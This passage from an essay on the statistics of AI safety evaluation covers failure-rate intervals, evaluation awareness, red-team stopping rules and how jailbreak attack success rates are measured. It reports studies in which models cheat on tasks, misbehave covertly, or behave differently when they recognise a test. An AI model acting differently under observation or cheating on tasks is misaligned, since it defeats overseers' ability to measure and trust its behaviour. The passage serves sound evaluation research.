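where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. More runs reduce only the second term. Miller gives an example in which the success rates of the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $\rho$ equal to 1/3. A second run cuts the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Treating all $nK$ answers as independent would ignore that limit.

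Repeated ratings of the same item by one model judge can be even less informative. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten such ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

### Prompts chosen because they are hard

Safety teams often collect prompts on which an earlier model failed. These prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but a failure rate measured on them applies only to prompts selected that way. The selection can also make a new model appear to improve on the old one. Suppose the old model's failure rates on individual prompts follow a Beta distribution with mean 1% and $d=1$. The evaluator runs each prompt once and keeps those that fail. On a second run, the old model would fail on only about half of them, because its average failure rate on the selected prompts is $(1+0.01)/(1+1)$, or 50.5%. A new model that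 is no safer would therefore seem to have halved the failure rate.

OpenAI's safety reports include a set of this kind, called Challenging Prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether it could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more common after a release. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hand-picked prompts predicted the direction correctly in 54% of cases, close to chance. A method that used a representative sample of past conversations was right in 92% of the same cases.

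### Categories that are known to differ

Before the test, an evaluator may know that some categories are more dangerous, for example that an AI model is more likely to break its rules in a long conversation than in reply to a single message. A hierarchical model that ignores this knowledge pulls the estimates for the dangerous categories towards those for the mild ones.

Suppose that 40 of the suite's 50 categories have a failure rate of 1% and the other ten, which use long conversations, have a rate of 30%. The overall mean is 6.8%, and a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance has $d=3.7$. With five prompts per category, the model's estimate for a dangerous category averages 20% instead of 30%. Such a category shows no failures 17% of the time, and its 95% upper bound is then 14%, which is below the true rate. Coverage for the dangerous categories is therefore 83%.

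The mild categories have 100% coverage, so the average over the suite is about 97%, which hides the shortfall.

### These items or the population behind them

The earlier distinction between a benchmark's fixed questions and the population of similar questions comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a 2026 report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. They call accuracy on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the population "generalized accuracy". They analysed 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

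Their main tool is the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the log-odds that model $a$ answers question $i$ correctly is $\alpha_a+b_i$, where $\alpha_a$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's easiness. The $b_i$ come from a shared normal distribution with unknown variance. The analysis can therefore separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

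NIST reports that the usual interval, based on the average score and its standard error, is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. The mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The tested models scored roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, but their results varied in different ways. On the task about small tables of data, they were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their performance varied more between questions, than on the task about whether arguments are logically valid. To illustrate the effect on an interval, suppose each task has 100 questions with five runs each, and the correlation between runs is 0.8 on the table task and 0.2 on the logic task.

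| Correlation between runs | Standard error for these 100 questions | Standard error for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 0.2 | 1.5 points | 2.3 points |

The task with the more precise result for its own questions has the less precise result for new ones, so a single error bar can't show the precision of both results.

The mixed model still assumes that the remaining differences between questions are exchangeable, and it needs informative labels to explain those differences. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to difficulty for the language models. Sorting attacks into "easy" and "hard" by intuition may likewise not produce a useful grouping.

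### From the suite to deployed use

Generalized accuracy concerns questions like those in the test suite, but users may send different ones. Kaur argues that a model can pass every test and still fail for most users if it fails only on requests that are almost absent from the suite but common in deployment. Passing every test therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption that links the test prompts to the prompts users send.

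Kaur compared two standard safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity on a word-based measure was 0.18 between benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. This does not show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, because the queries came mostly from ordinary users and there is no large public collection of real attacks.

An evaluator can use a prior to express an assumption about how the failure rate in deployment relates to the rate in the suite, but can't test that assumption by running the suite. Suppose the evaluator believes that the difference between the log-odds of failure in deployment and in the suite is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Even if unlimited testing showed that the suite's failure rate was exactly 1%, the 95% interval for the deployed rate would still run from 0.14% to 6.7%, and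 its width would come entirely from the prior. A reference prior doesn't help, because repeating the suite provides no information about the difference.

Evidence about the link between failure rates in testing and in deployment has to come from deployment. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that broke a rule to forecast the new model's failure rate in deployment, and compared forecasts with real rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour across three releases. Forecasts and real rates were strongly correlated on a logarithmic scale (0.91), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

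Errors of that size are large compared with the sampling error that a credible interval describes. In the worst case for GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Two failures in 100,000 independent conversations would give a Jeffreys upper bound of only 5.5 per 100,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

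The forecasts were also no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay as it was under the previous model. That assumption was hard to improve on because many rates had hardly changed. Rates often varied more within one deployment than between consecutive releases, though updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. An interval for a deployed rate therefore needs a stated time period.

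### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Its failure rate on the suite is then not a reliable guide to its failure rate in real use, even if the suite contains the right kinds of request. In the OpenAI study, a GPT-5.2 classifier labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

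Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on the effects. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little causal effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour.

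The effect can differ between models and between tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models. Outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when the request was framed as hypothetical. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 21 of 140 framing effects were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance at the 5% level. Compliance on HarmBench rose by up to 30 points.

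Newer models may react more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as "very tentative", that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line identified the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

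Suppose an evaluator saw 7 failures in 100 runs with that line. The Jeffreys interval would be 3.2% to 13.2%. It could have good coverage for runs with the line but would miss the 34% rate without it, and more runs with the line would only narrow the interval. The evaluator also cannot assume that the error is always in the same direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model could behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

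A correction would need an estimate of the effect, which developers do not always publish. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. According to cheema, the report gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

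### Grouping, covariates and reweighting

The simplest fix is to treat the request as the unit of analysis. With 20 requests and 10 paraphrases of each, the evaluator can calculate the failure rate for each request and base the interval on the variation among those 20 rates. Alternatively, the evaluator can fit a beta-binomial model to the failure counts per request. Both methods assume that the requests are exchangeable and correctly grouped. If two requests come from the same template, grouping by request accounts for only part of the correlation.

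Covariates are recorded features of a prompt, such as its language, its length or the kind of attack. For the suite with ten dangerous categories, the model could be

$$\operatorname{logit}\theta_i=\alpha+\beta z_i+u_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for long conversations and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is a random difference between categories. The dangerous categories then shrink towards each other and no longer towards the mild ones. This assumes that the categories are exchangeable once the model has allowed for $z_i$. If every failure occurs in long conversations, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\beta$ is infinite and the prior on $\beta$ largely determines the estimate for the mild categories.

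Reweighting changes the mix of prompts to match a target population. If prompts of kind $g$ make up a share $w_g$ of that population and fail at rate $\theta_g$, the target rate is $\sum_g w_g\theta_g$. Suppose a suite has 100 hard prompts with 30 failures and 100 ordinary prompts with none, and hard prompts make up 1% of real use. The raw failure rate is 15%, but the reweighted rate is $0.01\times30\%$, or 0.3%. The upper bound on the reweighted rate is far higher, because ordinary prompts make up 99% of real use and 100 of them without a failure only show that their failure rate is below 3%. The hard prompts add almost nothing to the precision of the reweighted estimate.

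Reweighting requires correct weights and some test prompts of every kind that occurs in real use. The model must also fail at the same rate on each kind of prompt in the suite as in deployment. This last condition does not hold if the model recognises the suite as a test and behaves differently. Reweighting cannot correct for that unless the model responds to some of the test prompts as it would to real ones.

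Williams and colleagues suggest using the same idea for very rare failures, by sampling more of the conversations likely to cause them and then correcting for the imbalance. This saves effort if failures are concentrated where the evaluator expects them. To make the correction, the evaluator must know the probability that each prompt was selected, which red teamers cannot supply if they choose each attack based on earlier results.

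## Red teams that choose and stop their attempts

Red teamers usually look at the result of one attempt before they choose the next. They pursue approaches that seem promising and drop the rest. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes the share of successful attempts depend on the tester's skill and persistence as well as on the model. (A successful attempt counts as a failure by the model.)

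Suppose a tester has ten approaches. One works half the time and the other nine never work, so an approach picked at random succeeds 5% of the time. The tester picks an approach at random for each attempt until one succeeds, then keeps using the approach that worked. The expected share of successes is 21% over 20 attempts and 45.5% over 200, although the model doesn't change. If the tester treated 91 successes in 200 attempts as a binomial sample, the 95% Jeffreys interval would be 39% to 52%, far above the 5% success rate of a randomly picked approach.

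The order of these outcomes affects their probability, so they are not exchangeable. In the first two attempts, a success followed by a clean response has a probability of $0.05\times0.5$, or 2.5%, while a clean response followed by a success has a probability of $0.95\times0.05$, or 4.75%. A prior on a single success rate would make the two orders equally probable.

Recording which approach the tester used on each attempt preserves much of the information. The choice of the next approach depends only on results already seen, so the probability of that choice does not depend on the unknown success rates and drops out of the likelihood. The likelihood then has one binomial term for each approach. But this requires a fixed list of approaches, and human red teamers invent new ones as they go.

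### Stopping at the first success

Even if every attempt has the same chance of success, the tester's decision about when to stop affects the analysis. Suppose two testers each report one success in 20 attempts. One had planned to make 20 attempts. The other had planned to stop at the first success, which came on attempt 20. The probabilities of their results are

$$20\,\theta(1-\theta)^{19}\quad\text{and}\quad\theta(1-\theta)^{19}.$$

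The factor of 20 cancels in Bayes' theorem, so the same prior would give both testers the same posterior. Their reference priors differ, however. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, use the fact that the Fisher information in such a test is the expected number of attempts multiplied by the information in one attempt. Waiting for the first success takes $1/\theta$ attempts on average, so

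$$i(\theta)=\frac1\theta\cdot\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)},\qquad \pi(\theta)\propto\frac{1}{\theta\sqrt{1-\theta}} .$$

This prior gives more weight to low rates than Beta(1/2, 1/2) does, because the test runs longer when successes are rare and so yields more information.

| Plan | Reference posterior | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 20 attempts | Beta(1.5, 19.5) | 7.1% | 18.0% |
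| Stop at the first success | Beta(1, 19.5) | 4.9% | 14.2% |

Confidence bounds also depend on when the tester planned to stop. If the only failure in 20 attempts comes on the last one, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 21.6% for a tester who planned 20 attempts and 14.6% for one who planned to stop at the first failure.

When successes are rare and the tester stops at the first one, the reference prior for that plan gives very nearly 95% coverage for both the upper and the lower 95% bound. With Beta(1/2, 1/2), the upper bound has 98% coverage and the lower bound 84%. Sun and Berger report a similar pattern for a tester who stops at the second success when the true rate is 10%. The true rate fell below the 95% lower bound 11.4% of the time with Beta(1/2, 1/2) and 5.2% of the time with the prior for that plan. That prior was not always better, since at a true rate of 50% its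 upper bound had 93.8% coverage, against 96.5% for Beta(1/2, 1/2).

Ignoring a plan to stop at the first success is a cautious mistake, because it makes the upper bound too high. Assuming such a plan when there was none is dangerous, because it makes the bound too low. Suppose a tester planned 20 attempts and got one success, but analysed the result as if the plan had been to stop there. The bound would be 14.2%. If the true rate is just above that, exactly one success occurs in 15% of tests, and the bound is too low in all of them, so coverage is at most 85%. Dividing one success by the number of attempts is worse than either analysis. A tester who always stops at the first success and uses this method will report an average rate of 15.8% when the true rate is 5%.

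The stop-at-first-success prior is improper, and Bernardo notes that this design assumes a success is certain to come eventually. Real red teams have a budget. If a team stops at the first success or after $M$ attempts, whichever comes first, the expected number of attempts is $[1-(1-\theta)^M]/\theta$. Sun and Berger's formula then gives

$$\pi(\theta)\propto\frac{1}{\theta}\sqrt{\frac{1-(1-\theta)^M}{1-\theta}} ,$$

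which is a proper prior. But it makes a test with no successes look even better than Beta(1/2, 1/2) does. After 100 clean attempts the 95% upper bound is about 1.6%, compared with 1.9%. A model with a true rate just above 1.6% has a 20% chance of producing 100 clean responses, so coverage there is only 80%. The Clopper–Pearson bound of 3.0% is valid under both plans, because the probability of 100 clean responses is $(1-\theta)^{100}$ either way.

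### The likelihood principle

The two testers with one success in 20 have the same evidence about the model but different upper bounds. This violates the likelihood principle, which holds that a result's likelihood function contains all of its evidence, and therefore that the tester's reason for stopping is irrelevant. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought this idea was scandalous when he heard it in 1952 but later could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

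*Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out that, when the prior depends on the sampling rule, a Bayesian result depends on the researcher's unknown intentions, and that the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers had criticised frequentist methods for the same reason. The objection is awkward for objective Bayesians because critics of confidence intervals have often made it.

Bernardo replies that the likelihood principle applies after the data are in, while a reference prior is derived beforehand for a particular design. He suggests reporting reference posteriors for several designs as a sensitivity analysis. In *Non-informative priors do not exist*, a dialogue published by Irony and Singpurwalla (1997), he says that such a posterior is the answer to a "what if" question and changes with the experiment.

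Coverage gives an evaluator a reason to want the bounds to differ between stopping rules. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) argues that stopping rules matter because they change a test's error probabilities, whatever the experimenter intended. Suppose a developer needs a 95% upper bound of at most 1% on a failure rate. The Clopper–Pearson method requires 299 prompts with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. If the developer checks at each of these points and stops as soon as the model qualifies, a model with a true failure rate of 1% will qualify 10.7% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer could keep adding prompts without limit, the model would be certain to qualify eventually.

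A uniform prior gives nearly the same bounds, and its posterior is not adjusted for the extensions. The posterior is still correct for that prior, and its intervals still have exact coverage under any stopping rule when averaged over that prior. But coverage falls below the nominal level at some true rates, including those just above the developer's threshold. A regulator who wants a guarantee at each fixed rate therefore needs to know the stopping rule and should ask for it before the test begins.

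Even when the stopping rule is known, there may be no formula for the expected number of attempts, which is needed to calculate the prior. In that case, Sun and Berger simulate the whole experiment many times at each candidate rate. No one can do this for a team that stops when it gets tired, reaches a deadline or finds something worth reporting. Their theory also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same success rate, so it does not cover a team that learns from its results.

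### Success per attempt and success within k attempts

Researchers use "attack success rate" for several quantities that respond differently to effort. One is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Another is the share of requests for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If attempts at a request are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, that request succeeds within $k$ attempts with probability

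$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rate of 1% per attempt, which becomes about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. But the average rate per attempt does not determine the rate after $k$ attempts, because some requests can have higher rates than others. All three cases below average 1% per attempt.

| How success rates vary between requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
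|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a rate of 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| Beta distribution with $d=1$ | 1% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| One request in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, the average rate of success within $k$ attempts is highest when all requests have the same success rate. An upper bound for one attempt can therefore be converted into an upper bound for $k$, but the result may be useless. If an evaluator tries 250 requests once each and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound is 1.2% for one attempt and 70% for 100 attempts.

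Nguyen and colleagues measured both quantities for Llama 2 7B on 50 harmful requests with their original wording. With one response per request, a language-model judge found no successes, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate. With 100 responses per request, the same judge counted 50% of the requests as successes. The two results are compatible, since a success rate of 0.7% per response, if equal for all requests, would produce a 50% success rate within 100 attempts. The 5.8% bound is therefore valid for a user who asks once, but it is of little use for estimating the success rate of a user who asks 100 times.

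Repetition also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. In the 100-response experiment, a check for refusal phrases counted every request as a success and a trained classifier counted 80%, while one researcher, reading informally, found about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 harmless responses to each, if its mistakes were independent.

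The spread in success rates between requests can change even when the average does not. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of 49 randomness settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with randomness. More randomness lowered the success rate for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to a small positive rate, which can give a good chance of at least one success in 49 attempts.

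### The best of several settings

Most automated attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers often report the success rate of the best one. This rate tends to rise as they try more settings, even if all the settings are equally good. Suppose 36 settings all have a true success rate of 10%, and a researcher tests each on 100 separate requests. The 95% Jeffreys interval for the setting with the most successes will contain 10% in only 47% of such studies. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the setting on one group of requests and measure its success rate on another. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the rate on new requests from the best rate on the original ones.

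Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much an attack's success rate depends on its settings. They tested one attack at nine settings and another at 36, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The last column gives what they call union coverage, the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeded.

| Settings | Model | Mean success rate | Best setting | At least one setting |
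|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| 9 | Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| 36 | Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| 36 | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| 36 | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

A 95% Jeffreys interval based on the best result among the 36 settings on Mistral-7B would be 72% to 88%. It contains neither the mean across settings nor the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeded. Testing more requests would narrow the interval but would not bring it closer to either value.

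Maple and colleagues propose that researchers report union coverage along with a sensitivity measure,

$$\frac{\text{best rate}-\text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}} .$$

The second summary measure is 0.425 for the nine settings on Mistral-7B and 0.803 for the 36. Reporting the results for every setting would be a clear improvement, but both this measure and the mean depend on which settings the researcher chooses. Adding 36 settings that never work would halve the mean and raise the second measure to 0.90, although the attack would be no less effective. Maple and colleagues recognise part of this problem and ask researchers to state the distribution of settings behind the mean.

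Union coverage also combines the effect of varying the settings with the effect of making more attempts. The larger experiment made 36 attempts per request. If every attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of success, 99.8% of requests would succeed at least once, even if all the attempts used the same setting. To show that different settings expose different weaknesses, researchers would have to compare the union with the same number of repeated runs at one setting.

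### When published rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison is meaningful when the underlying quantities are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and the reported rates are valid measurements of those quantities. Either condition can fail even when the interval is narrow.

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The higher figure came from choosing the best of 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, while the lower came from a single final response. With 392 attempts, any request with a success rate of at least 1% per attempt has at least a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack is more effective for the same effort.

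Chouldechova and colleagues reached a success rate of 0.83 on Llama 2 7B by repetition alone. The best of 17 attack methods on that model reached 0.88, though with a different judge. Much of an elaborate attack's apparent power can therefore come from the number of attempts.

Measurement can fail even when the quantities match. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, only one was a request where complying would clearly violate the policy being tested. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

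Nguyen and colleagues show that changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In their original test on the model Vicuna, the first attack succeeded on 64% of requests and the second on 32%. The first could use up to 25 responses per request in five separate searches, while the second had a single response. When both had at most five responses, the first attack's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The first attack also went from five searches to one, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the response limit. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the complete runs and do not claim statistical significance.

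### Estimating the rate of a fixed procedure

An adaptive attack can still have a well-defined success rate if the evaluator treats the whole session as one trial. Before testing, the evaluator fixes the attacker's tools, the rules for choosing each attempt, the maximum number of attempts and the criterion for success. The evaluator then starts each session fresh with a randomly drawn request and records whether the attacker succeeded within the allowed attempts. The sessions are exchangeable even though the attempts within each session depend on each other.

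If the evaluator also fixes the number of sessions in advance, the binomial model applies and the reference prior for the session success rate is Beta(1/2, 1/2). With 3 successes in 20 sessions, the 95% interval is 4.4% to 35%. Those counts give the same interval whether each session allows five attempts or 500, but the rate being estimated is different. Stopping a session at its first success doesn't affect the interval either, because the remaining attempts could not change that session's result.

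Recording the attempt on which each session succeeded provides more information without further testing. If the three successes came on attempts 4, 17 and 38, then one of the 20 sessions succeeded within ten attempts and three succeeded within 50. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several attempt budgets like this. They also warn that multiple responses within one run are not repeated trials of the complete procedure, so measuring how much the results vary requires repeating whole runs.

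For automated attacks, a fresh start means erasing everything the attacker learned in earlier sessions. Human attackers remember what worked, so sessions by the same team are related and later ones may succeed more often. If five teams each run four sessions, and sessions by the same team have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9 and the 20 sessions provide about as much information as 10.5 independent ones. The team is the sampling unit for a claim about what other teams could do, so the strength of that claim depends partly on how the evaluator recruited the five teams.

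The number of sessions limits what an evaluator can certify. Twenty independent sessions without a success give a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 13.9% on the session success rate, even if they include thousands of attempts. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 such sessions, which is practical for an automated attacker but expensive for human teams. The bound applies only to the procedure and budget that the evaluator tested.
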